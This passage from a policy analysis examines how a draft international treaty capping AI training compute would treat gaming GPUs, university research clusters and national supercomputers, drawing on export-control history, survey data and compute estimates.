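The American limits applied only to single machines, a weakness that matters more for chip surrender than the embarrassment over the G4. By 2000, researchers were routinely connecting cheap computers into clusters. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), by Congress's auditors, found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from freely available parts, when the licensing limit was 28,000. On paper, 25 Power Macs would have been enough for a cluster that powerful. One of the clusters in the report was at a research centre in India, a third-tier country.

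Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. They also said that people in China and India already had the expertise. GAO found that none of the three alternatives to MTOPS it examined would solve the problem. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, adopted a new measure of performance, but it also rated computers and did not indicate who might connect them.

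A GAO official told the Senate hearing that an inspection after delivery could establish where a computer was and what kind of building it was in, but not what its owner used it for. Finding that out took highly trained, expensive technicians, and the buyer's government might not cooperate. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers no longer fast enough to need control.

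Licensing worked better for large machines. In 1997 American officials traced a Sun computer to a Chinese military research institute and got it back. Gary Milhollin, who supported the controls, told the Senate hearing that the Commerce Department met its deadlines in over 90 per cent of cases and approved over 90 per cent of applications. He attributed its speed to the removal of most goods from the control list, which was about a tenth as long as during the Cold War.

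### The rules since October 2023

The present chip controls began in October 2022. A chip required a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 on TPP, the performance measure MIRI later borrowed, and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rules did not mention gaming cards, and at first did not cover them, because their links were too slow. Nvidia then slowed the links on two data-centre chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800, which were still good enough to train large models.

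The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which now runs the controls, responded in October 2023 by dropping the condition about links. This brought the fastest gaming cards under the rule, so BIS distinguished chips "designed or marketed for use in data centers" from other chips.

A data-centre chip needs a licence if its score is at least 4,800, or if its score is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density threshold stops makers from avoiding the rule by selling many small, efficient chips in place of a large one. Exporters can ship an intermediate group of weaker data-centre chips to China after notifying BIS.

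Chips for other uses, including gaming cards, face no restriction below a score of 4,800, whatever their density. Above that score, the exporter can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. For a shipment to China, the exporter must notify BIS beforehand, and BIS can refuse.

The distinction depends more on the product than on the chip inside it. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card and its L40S data-centre card use the same chip design, known as AD102, but only the RTX 4090 qualifies for the exception. The RTX PRO 6000, a more recent professional card, comes in workstation and server editions, both with the same chip and 96 GB of memory. Under the wording of the test, only the workstation edition has a claim to the exception.

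### Cards made to fit

The RTX 4090 scores 5,285, about 10 per cent above the limit. The exception was available in principle, but Nvidia stopped selling the card in mainland China in November 2023 and announced a slower one, the RTX 4090 D, at the end of December. It did the same with the next generation:

| Chip | Sold for | TPP score | Limit that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 4,800 |
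| RTX 4090 D (China) | Gaming | 4,707 | 4,800 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 4,800 |
| RTX 5090 D (China) | Gaming | 4,750 | 4,800 |
| H20 (China) | Data centres | 2,368 | 2,400 |

All three Chinese versions came within 2 per cent of the limit. Any competent manufacturer will design close to a firm limit, and doing so complies with the law. Whoever picks the number is therefore in practice setting the specification of the next product.

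Nvidia reduced the AI performance of its two export-compliant gaming cards in different ways. For the RTX 4090 D, it switched off about a tenth of the processor's cores, which also made games slightly slower. The RTX 5090 D kept every graphics core of the full card but lost about 29 per cent of its rated AI speed. A manufacturer can therefore make a gaming card slower at AI without slowing games, at least on its rated figures. Nvidia already limited AI performance for commercial reasons. Its gaming cards run at half speed in the 32-bit mode usual for training, while professional cards with the same silicon run at full speed.

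The controls also covered memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the American government told chip companies that they needed licences for chips with as much memory bandwidth as the H20, and press reports put the limit at 1,400 gigabytes per second. Officials had written the rule with a data-centre chip in mind, but it also affected the RTX 5090 D, a gaming card with 1,792 gigabytes per second. That August Nvidia replaced the card in China with a second version that had 1,344 gigabytes per second and 24 GB of memory, down from 32 GB.

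### How large a stockpile could become

Chinese laboratories could evade US export controls by buying gaming cards in bulk. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, assessed this risk. It cited news reports that Chinese resellers were stockpiling the cards and that workshops were adapting them for servers by adding memory or changing their shape. Such workshops have since sold RTX 4090s with the memory doubled to 48 GB.

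The study simulated three scenarios to 2035. In the baseline, Chinese buyers import cards legally and take care not to provoke stricter rules. IAPS considered this scenario likely if controls on Chinese chip making largely worked and policy on gaming cards did not change much. In the massive investment scenario, buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS used this as an upper bound but thought it implausible, since purchases on that scale would probably alarm BIS. In the improved enforcement scenario, buyers have less access to legal imports and have to smuggle some cards.

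A well-funded buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would reduce the total to about a third. For comparison, developers at the time typically trained leading models on tens of thousands of data-centre chips.

IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. But a gaming card cost less than a tenth as much, so it offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. Later prices support this. At its launch price, an RTX 5090 offered 3.3 to 6.5 times as much rated speed per dollar as an H100, depending on which of Nvidia's two ratings one uses.

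IAPS expected a stockpiler to face awkward drivers, cards that did not fit server racks and a software licence that forbids data-centre use, but judged that substantial engineering effort could overcome all of these problems. The stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computation as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It would not be enough to keep China level with the frontier, and would probably provide at most a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips.

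Even so, IAPS advised BIS to keep the distinction between consumer and data-centre chips for now. Chip designers can work around almost any technical definition, and IAPS knew of no proposal good enough to replace the existing test. It wanted BIS to look for a better one while monitoring where the cards went, and to deny the exception to blacklisted organisations and to any future gaming card highly suitable for large AI workloads. Manufacturers would have to check their distributors more carefully and could void the warranties of cards in Chinese data centres.

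### The forecasts after two years

IAPS said that interest in gaming cards would depend on the alternatives, and Chinese developers have had several. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, data-centre chips that Nvidia had adapted to comply with the 2022 rule. If MIRI's lower estimate is right, smugglers have brought in H100s by the hundred thousand. Other companies have rented chips in foreign data centres, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200. A laboratory that can get any of these has little reason to wire together gaming cards, so the modest use of them so far is weak evidence that the exemption is safe.

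Chip consolidation would change that. If a treaty closed the other routes, gaming cards could go from the last choice to the first for someone who wanted to train a model in secret. The comparison with China's own chips would no longer be very reassuring either. A stockpile equal to a fifth of the country's domestic supply is a small addition while the other chips are in use, but once inspectors had gathered those chips into monitored buildings, the gaming cards could be the largest pool of computing power outside them.

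Gaming cards have fallen further behind data-center chips, as the study expected. An H100 is about six times as fast as an RTX 4090 on Nvidia's like-for-like ratings, and the newer B200 is nearly 11 times as fast as an RTX 5090. Each card in a stockpile therefore adds less computing power relative to the frontier, although gaming cards still get faster with every generation.

The forecast about GPT-5 has proved less accurate. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that it took less computation to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Anthropic has also disclosed the modest size of its 2026 training runs. IAPS was reassured that a stockpile would fall short of parity in computation, but the same amount of computation can now produce a more capable model than in 2024.

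By the study's ratio, 300,000 gaming cards would train about as fast as 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if those chips were only H100s, they would exceed the draft treaty's training limit within hours. IAPS considered it possible to collect that many gaming cards legally under the rules at the time.

### Nvidia's objection, and the rule of November 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration proposed extending chip controls to most of the world, with limits on how many advanced chips each country could import. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Biden administration proposes new rules on exporting AI chips* quoted Ned Finkle, a vice president at Nvidia, who objected that the rules would cover technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". An unnamed industry executive also said the rules would restrict chips for video games, but the government denied this.

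Finkle was right about the technology. The RTX 4090 scores above 4,800, and so does the RTX 5090, which Nvidia had announced a week earlier. This does not mean a gamer in Lisbon would have needed a licence, because the regulations still contained the exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The proposal also exempted orders of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs, far more than any household would buy. Nvidia opposed the whole framework and had a commercial interest in defeating it, and gaming PCs made a more sympathetic example than data centres. Anyone drafting a surrender treaty should expect the same argument, even if the treaty exempts gamers, and a vague definition would make it harder to answer.

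The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. BIS has now formally withdrawn most of it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster to the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. The regulations still contain the phrase "designed or marketed for data centers". Retail sales of an RTX 5090 in those five countries would therefore depend on whether the exception for gaming cards applies there.

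The rule's main innovation is a limit on total computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That equals about 760 H100s or 1,790 RTX 5090s. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips among networked buildings.

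The limit covers chips in the main advanced-computing category, which includes the RTX 5090 because of its score. Two thousand RTX 5090s in a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers would seem to need a licence. Three thousand RTX 5090 Ds there would seem not to need one, despite their higher total score, because each card scores below 4,800 and so falls outside the category. The MIRI treaty avoids this problem by adding up all the chips that someone could use for AI, including slower ones.

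### What an exemption by product type can do

Exempting gaming cards as a product spares homes from inspection and lets officials question only a handful of companies. The exemption also lasts longer than a performance limit. The RTX 5090 scores 27 per cent higher than the RTX 4090, yet ordinary buyers in most countries needed no new permission to buy it. When officials controlled computers by a performance number alone, they revised the limits five times in eight years and still restricted the Power Mac.

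The exemption for gaming cards also gives manufacturers a reason to keep them distinct from data-centre chips. Nvidia wants companies to buy its expensive data-centre chips, so it already has a motive to make gaming cards less useful for AI. A government could strengthen that motive by making the exemption conditional on the card's design, such as a limit on its memory or training speed. IAPS warned that the commercial incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only product American companies could sell in China. The same might happen under a treaty that stopped private sales of data-centre chips everywhere.

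The exemption fails when someone fills a warehouse with exempt gaming cards. GAO found a similar problem with clusters of desktop computers. A better definition of a gaming card would not help, because every card in the warehouse would still meet it.

A treaty could leave sales of individual cards alone and still count cards that are kept together, as the MIRI draft does when 38 RTX 5090s share a building. Enforcing that would depend on noticing the purchases. Under the draft, governments would monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, which by its formula would include three RTX 5090s bought together. A family buying a card for each of three children could trigger that monitoring. Requiring distributors to report orders of several dozen cards would leave families out and still reveal someone filling a warehouse, unless the buyer spread the orders among many shops and names.

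## Small research clusters

An exemption for gaming cards would do little for universities and hospitals, because their clusters consist mainly of data-centre and workstation chips. The size limit for exempt clusters matters more to them.

### What researchers have

Most academic researchers work with very few chips. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use 8 to 16. Only 10 per cent had access to H100s. Four A100s, the data-centre chip that Nvidia sold before the H100, equal about 1.3 H100s. One American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop with four RTX 3090 gaming cards, which together are less than a third as fast as one H100.

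*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) relies on a small sample recruited through word of mouth and social media. A larger survey of NLP researchers, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023), included people at small companies. Of the 229 respondents who reported how many GPUs they could use, 62 per cent had fewer than eight, while 15 people had access to 86 per cent of the total. When hardware is this concentrated, a size limit can exempt most researchers and still cover most of the chips.

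Universities own many more AI chips than any one researcher can use, because many groups share a central machine. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, describes a typical shared machine as having a few hundred data-centre GPUs. Columbia University's *HPC Cluster Footprint* lists 142 AI chips in its Insomnia cluster, only six of them H100s. Montana State University's *Computational Resources* lists 152, including 16 H100s. Princeton University's *AI at Princeton* (2024) reports 300 H100s. *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026) reports that the institute has expanded to 1,144 GPUs of four types.

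The table converts these by rated 16-bit speed and by memory. The last column assumes that all the chips work on a single training run, each at half its rated speed.

| Cluster | AI chips | H100-equivalents by speed | H100-equivalents by memory | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, Insomnia | 142 | about 30 | about 90 | 2.1 years |
| Montana State, Tempest | 152 | about 40 | about 85 | 1.6 years |
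| Princeton | 300 | 300 | 300 | 78 days |
| Harvard, Kempner | 1,144 | about 950 | about 1,430 | 25 days |

None of the four would be exempt under a limit of 16. A limit of 64 would exempt Columbia and Montana State if it counted only speed, but would exempt neither if it also counted memory, as the MIRI draft does. A limit of 1,000 would exempt Princeton, and also Harvard if it did not count memory. It would not exempt the University of Texas at Austin, which reports having more than 5,000 GPUs (UT Austin, 2025).

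A limit of 16 falls roughly between the servers a laboratory buys for itself and the machine a campus shares. The memory rule would also cover some slow laboratory hardware, such as three eight-chip A100 servers with 80 GB per chip, which together are slower than eight H100s.

Hospitals and small firms disclose less about their clusters. Beth Israel Lahey Health (2026), a hospital group in Massachusetts, is building a research cluster with a grant from Dell. RCR Wireless reports that the Mayo Clinic has bought an unspecified number of eight-chip B200 servers to train models on pathology slides. Even one of these servers exceeds the MIRI limit, so the clinic would have to declare its cluster.

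### What the chips are for

In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 70 to 80 per cent of researchers used their GPUs for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), running models or training small ones. More than half analysed models, which includes interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its output. Only 17 per cent trained language models of up to a billion weights from scratch.

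Pythia-1B, a small open model from a family that its developers built for studying how language models learn, shows how much computation such a project takes. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. Pythia-1B has about a billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × 10⁹ × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is less than a fifth of the level at which the draft treaty would require approval. Khandelwal and colleagues timed short stretches of training and estimated that four A100s could reproduce the model in 18 days.

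The largest Pythia model tested has 6.9 billion weights and takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to train, or 32 days on eight H100s. That much compute is just above the treaty's lower threshold, so even a laboratory exempt from surrendering its chips would need permission to train the model.

Small clusters could also train some famous scientific models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²³ operations in about five months. Fine-tuning can take far less computation. Researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model with public weights.

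Larger clusters let a university run many such projects at once or attempt something closer to industrial work. Harvard can now reserve almost 400 H200s for one project. A robotics researcher there told John that the cluster makes it possible to build the kind of foundation models usually found only in large industrial laboratories.

### The case for an exemption

Sastry and colleagues advised governments to exclude small-scale AI computing from controls, chiefly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power over an important resource. They were considering rules for training runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have cost at least $100 million on rented chips. They observed that no university laboratory or start-up would be doing training runs that large.

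The advice applies only partly to the MIRI draft, which would ban runs a hundred times smaller. It fits the clusters at Columbia and Montana State, which would need well over a year of uninterrupted work to reach the banned level. Their users would also notice such a run. Hundreds of people share a machine of this kind, and the Kempner Institute's executive director said that most institutions would have to stop all other work for months to carry out a large project. The advice fits Princeton's cluster much less well, because it could finish a banned run in a summer.

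Inspecting small clusters would also take many visits for the amount of hardware involved. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) counted 87 clusters at German universities and universities of applied sciences. The study sorted them by conventional processors, so some may have few AI chips. But if most exceeded the limit, Germany's academic clusters alone would equal more than a tenth of the roughly 700 nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors worldwide.

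Small clusters also let people outside the AI companies check those companies' work. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and Allen and Taufer cite a count that found none from academia. In the Llama 2 experiment, outside researchers showed that a company's safety training was easy to undo. Khandelwal and colleagues give another example, from computer vision. Researchers at first credited the success of CLIP, a model that links images with text, to its training objective, and controlled experiments showed only about three years later that they had given the objective too much credit. If more groups could afford such experiments, they might catch errors like this sooner.

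Independent safety research would arguably matter more during a halt, since one purpose of halting is to give researchers time to make AI safe. The draft treaty would allow special permission for safety evaluations, but researchers who need permission are less independent than those with their own machine.

### The case against

A research cluster is much easier to enlarge than a home computer because a university machine room already has racks, cooling, fast networking and technicians, and buying another server is routine. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* describes one that opened in spring 2023 with 144 A100s, or about 45 H100-equivalents, and added 384 H100s that autumn, bringing it to about 430 H100-equivalents. The 2026 expansion more than doubled that. A cluster that was safely exempt when a treaty took effect could be ten times as large within a year, after a single order.

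Many exempt clusters could also add up to one dangerous cluster. To reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days at half their 16-bit speed, conspirators would need

10²⁴ ÷ (100 × 86,400 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 234 H100s.

If links between sites did not slow the work, that would mean 15 clusters under a limit of 16 chips, four under a limit of 64, or one under a limit of 1,000. Fifteen laboratories would have trouble keeping such a secret, but four might manage it. In practice slow links reduce speed, although developers have already trained language models on hardware in several places.

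Universities have innocent reasons to link their clusters. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* that computing capacity in American university clusters was growing by about 18 per cent a year, compared with 78 per cent in industry. They recommend that campuses pool their resources, use idle GPUs and explore decentralised training. An exemption for small clusters would have to forbid much of this, or treat the pooled machines as one cluster.

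Small clusters can also contribute to danger without training a dangerous model. Sastry and colleagues point out that more computing power probably helps researchers improve algorithms, because they can try more designs. Someone with 16,000 chips can then copy a method discovered on 16. The draft treaty would ban such research, but the ban is harder to enforce if experiments happen on machines that inspectors never see. Lowering the limit to 8 chips would not solve this, since eight H100s are enough for many small experiments.

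### Using the chips from a distance

Scher and colleagues do not consider it "overly onerous" for owners of small covered clusters to use their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Many academics also use chips remotely, so it matters little to them which building the chips are in. Harvard's Kempner cluster is in western Massachusetts, in a data centre that Boston-area universities share. Jetstream's *Configuration and specifications* (2025) lists 96 H100s in a cloud that American researchers use remotely. A researcher at Ohio State University's medical centre used a shared state-run cluster to cut protein-modelling experiments from months to days or weeks, according to the Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Revamped Ascend cluster supports AI, medical research, and education*.

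Research on patient data is harder to move to shared machines. American hospitals must follow HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health records, but it does not rule out sharing. The University of Utah's SCI Institute describes GPU servers that staff can switch between HIPAA-compliant work and open science. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's Clinical Research Supercomputer Core accepts private companies as users once they have had privacy and ethics training.

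The draft treaty would place foreign inspectors at monitored sites, and its technical body could examine all the training data for any run above 10²² FLOP. The draft would require this access to be logged and forbid inspectors to take data away, and it mentions health information as something to protect. Even so, a hospital's lawyers would have to approve showing patient records to foreign government officials. Most medical projects are probably too small to trigger this rule, but inspectors might still want to repeat part of a smaller run to check what it was, which would require its data. Sastry and colleagues discuss methods that would let an inspector learn only whether a computation obeyed the rules, but they do not assume that such methods will prove feasible and secure.

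Teaching would suffer less than research if the exemption for 16 H100-equivalents remained, because a department could surrender its research cluster and keep a server or two for its courses. Without that exemption, students would depend on machines that often give them little access. The German study found that only a few institutions explicitly offer their clusters for teaching and that ten clusters are open only to particular research groups, which could exclude students writing theses.

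The cost of remote use to a laboratory depends on who pays for the move. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that an eight-chip A100 machine cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years, and 85 per cent of their respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The MIRI plan would be less of a burden than these figures suggest, because laboratories would keep the chips they had bought and would need only space, power and technicians, though those could still be costly. UNMC charges outside users $4.99 per GPU-hour, so reproducing Pythia-1B on four GPUs would cost about $8,600 if the chips were as fast as A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues put the same run at about $800 on a laboratory's own A100s, though that covers only the hardware and assumes constant use for five years. A government that compelled the move could reasonably pay the hosting bill.

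Moving a cluster may also mean taking it apart. Montana State's cluster has 66 servers with GPUs and 40 without, and researchers use both. The draft asks governments to avoid keeping AI chips with unrelated hardware because mixing them makes monitoring harder, but it acknowledges that separating them is not strictly necessary. It should drop this request for universities.

The most serious objection is that owners would depend on the host. A host decides when to do maintenance, what software to support and whose problems to fix first. Researchers already wait up to two or three days for GPUs at their own institutions, and longer before deadlines. If the host were an AI company, academics studying the safety of its models would rely on it for their equipment. A treaty could require hosts to be public bodies or university consortia, like the one in Massachusetts, and guarantee owners access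 to their own chips. Even then, inspectors could have a cluster switched off if they were not satisfied about its use.

### Registration, or a higher limit for universities

Governments could instead require owners to register small clusters but let them stay where they are. Scher and colleagues expect national authorities to have easy access to records of academic chip purchases, and universities that already publish their inventories online would have little reason to object to sending them to a regulator. Registration would let regulators see when a cluster had grown, and having an unregistered cluster would itself be illegal.

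A register does not show how people use the chips, but the scheduling software on most university clusters already logs who ran each job, for how long and on how many chips. An inspector could compare those logs with electricity bills and talk to users. A determined administrator could falsify the logs, so inspections would have to be frequent enough to catch a banned run before it finished.

MIRI assumes that chips run at half their 8-bit speed. At that rate, one H100 performs about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations in the 90 days between the draft treaty's register updates, so 130 of them would be needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Registration with an inspection at each update could therefore replace relocation for clusters of up to roughly 100 H100-equivalents, including those at Columbia and Montana State. These checks would not reliably prevent further training of existing models, because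 the treaty's limit for that is ten times lower and 13 H100s could reach it between updates. But the draft already allows that risk by exempting clusters of 16, which nobody would inspect.

The main drawback is the number of sites. Inspectors might not be able to visit hundreds of campuses every quarter, and the draft would require governments to merge facilities if there were too many to monitor. If a treaty made chips scarce, a register of lightly guarded university buildings, each with half a million dollars' worth of hardware, would also be valuable to thieves. A secure central site would protect the chips better.

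A higher limit for accredited institutions, such as 64 H100-equivalents for universities and teaching hospitals, would need fewer inspectors, but it would favour institutions that are already well off. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71 per cent of users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023. Accreditation would probably favour the same universities and leave out start-ups. Because some universities do military research, neither the United States nor China would have much reason to trust the other's list of accredited institutions. A limit of 1,000 could not be justified even for accredited institutions, since Harvard's cluster could complete a banned run in under a month.

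Accreditation would be more credible if the treaty's technical body granted it and if institutions had to keep sharing their job logs, reporting new purchases and admitting inspectors to retain it. Those conditions amount to registration, and a small company could meet them as well as a university could.

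## National supercomputers for weather, physics and weapons research

National supercomputer centres would have the best case for accreditation, since governments own them and most publish what their machines do. The MIRI draft makes no allowance for this. It lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of covered chip clusters, whether the machine is used for weather forecasting or weapons simulation.

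Supercomputers above 10,000 H100-equivalents, like other large data centres, could usually stay where they are. Scher and colleagues add that technicians must be able to fit tamper-proof equipment and stop anyone removing chips. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move. The draft has no clear rule for machines between those sizes, a range that includes one of the world's best-known supercomputers.

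The draft's carve-outs from its training limits could cover any work that the head of the technical body considers safe. An approved project might be presumed to have permission for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, or be allowed under supervision to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, above which training is otherwise banned. The draft's examples don't include weather forecasting, but another of its articles encourages research on climate modelling, so a forecasting model would probably qualify. The United States and China could each veto a carve-out, including one for European meteorologists.

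### The same chips as an AI data centre

Physicists and AI developers used to want different computers. A simulation of the atmosphere or an explosion advances in many small steps, so scientists have usually used 64-bit numbers to keep rounding errors from building up. Neural networks work with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Modern GPUs support all three formats, and laboratories now buy the same GPUs as AI companies because they do far more arithmetic per watt than ordinary processors.

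The table gives the size of six machines in H100-equivalents. The times are how long one training run would take if it used the whole machine at half its rated 16-bit speed. The European weather centre's processors are no faster at 16-bit arithmetic than at 32-bit, so its time is for 32-bit arithmetic.

| Machine | Main chips | Main use | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
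| Solstice, United States (planned) | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | AI for science | about 228,000 | 2.5 hours |
| El Capitan, United States | 44,544 AMD MI300A | Nuclear weapons | about 44,000 | 13 hours |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | Simulation and AI | about 24,000 | 23 hours |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | Simulation, weather and AI | 10,752 | 2.2 days |
| Fugaku, Japan | 158,976 Fujitsu A64FX | Simulation | about 2,200 | 11 days |
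| European weather centre, Italy | about 16,000 AMD processors | Weather | about 150 | 10 months |

The GH200 combines a conventional processor with a GPU that has the same rated speed as an H100. Alps therefore exceeds the 10,000-chip threshold for staying in place by about 750 chips, not counting some older hardware. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) divides the machine into separate platforms for simulation, for weather and climate, and for machine learning. The divisions exist only in software, so staff can move a group of chips from one platform to another by changing its label and reconfiguring it. They did this to speed up the training of a language model.

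JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre, uses the same chip in larger numbers, and its operators promote it for both climate simulation and AI. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has 44,544 of AMD's MI300A chips, according to Lockwood's *El Capitan*. Each is about as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. At half its rated speed, the machine could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's ban threshold, in about 53 days.

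The MI300A also puts a conventional processor and a GPU in one package. Under the draft, governments should avoid keeping AI chips with unrelated hardware, but the GPUs in El Capitan, Alps and JUPITER cannot be separated from the conventional processors.

Fugaku, at the RIKEN institute in Kobe, has no GPUs, but a Japanese team that included RIKEN and Fujitsu used 13,824 of its processors to train Fugaku-LLM, a language model with 13 billion weights, on 380 billion tokens. The training took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token. That is three times the level at which the draft would require approval. Fugaku's size also falls between the draft's threshold for staying in place and its threshold for being moved.

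The last machine in the table is in Bologna and belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that supplies forecasts to national weather services. It has about a million processor cores but counts as only about half the number of H100s in Princeton's research cluster.

The newest supercomputers at American national laboratories no longer differ much from AI data centres. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, which Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago is to get through a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, and a smaller companion, Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell chips. Solstice would be larger than most companies' AI data centres. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee chose AMD's AI chips for a machine called Lux. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico picked Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin,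 for Mission, which will do classified weapons work.

### Training Apertus on Alps

Apertus is the clearest case of a scientific supercomputer producing a large language model. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with CSCS and released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in September 2025. They also published the training data and code, which few developers do. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages.

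The rule of six operations gives a quick estimate for the larger model:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The team's more exact figure is 6.74 × 10²⁴, nearly seven times the draft's ban threshold. The smaller model took about 7 × 10²³ by the same rule and would have been legal with inspectors' approval.

The team trained the larger model on 2,048 chips at first and later on 4,096, well under half of Alps. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, which implies that the chips ran at 32 per cent of their rated speed. The table assumes 50 per cent, so its times may be too short by more than a third. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, allowing for interruptions. At the speed the run eventually achieved, it would have crossed the 10²⁴ line after about nine days.

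Early runs were erratic until the staff moved the training data from hard disks to flash storage, worked around a fault in the GPU driver and patched the Linux kernel. Employees of Nvidia and HPE, the machine's manufacturer, helped. A secret project at a science centre would probably need similar help, and any of the outside engineers could become a whistleblower. But this protection is weaker now than in 2025, because Coles and colleagues published their solutions as a blueprint for other centres.

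Apertus 1.5 followed in October 2026. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe training the 70-billion-weight model on another 2 trillion tokens, using 2,048 chips. For about two weeks, another project needed all of Alps during working hours, so the training continued at night and at weekends. An exemption for machines that spend most of their time on science would therefore have let developers train a language model in the remaining hours.

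The additional training took at least 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A new model trained with that much compute would be legal with approval, but this was an update to an existing model. If the draft had taken effect between the two versions, the update would have used at least eight times the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training. The update to the smaller model, at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, would also have been illegal.

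None of this makes Apertus dangerous. Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious misuse of their models is the models' limited capability, since users can remove the safety training from any model with public weights. The ban would still hurt such projects, because universities would have to stop several years behind companies, which could keep running the much stronger models they already had. An exemption seems unlikely, because Apertus is a general-purpose model and the draft would restrict some of the research behind it. In small tests, the team's changes to the model's design and training method made training 30 to 40 per cent more efficient.

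### Weather forecasts from trained models

An exemption for weather computers can no longer assume that they do no AI training. In February 2025 ECMWF began operating the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a neural network trained on records of past weather. *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a review of weather data for Alpine energy producers, reports that AIFS makes a global ten-day forecast in minutes and uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional system. In July 2025 ECMWF added a version that produces 51 forecasts at once to show how uncertain the weather is.

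Training it took little computation. *AIFS* (2024) gives the figure as about a week on 64 A100s. Even at the chips' full rated speed, the total would be no more than

64 × 312 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

At a realistic speed, the run would fall below the draft's threshold for approval, and it used less than an eightieth of the banned amount. But the chips count as about 20 H100s, so they would still have to be in a monitored building.

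Later models could be larger. The AIFS team found that its training method still worked efficiently on 2,048 GPUs. A week on that many A100s would use at most 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which would be legal with inspectors' approval. Training runs for forecasting models could therefore grow roughly thirtyfold without an exemption from the ban, although meteorologists would need one to avoid waiting for approval each time.

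Where the training happens matters more than its size. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), which describes a later version, acknowledges computing time on two research supercomputers, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. An exemption for weather services' own computers would not cover some of the training those services depend on. Extending it to every machine that had trained a weather model would exempt both supercomputers, which are among Europe's largest general-purpose GPU systems.

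### Exemption by purpose

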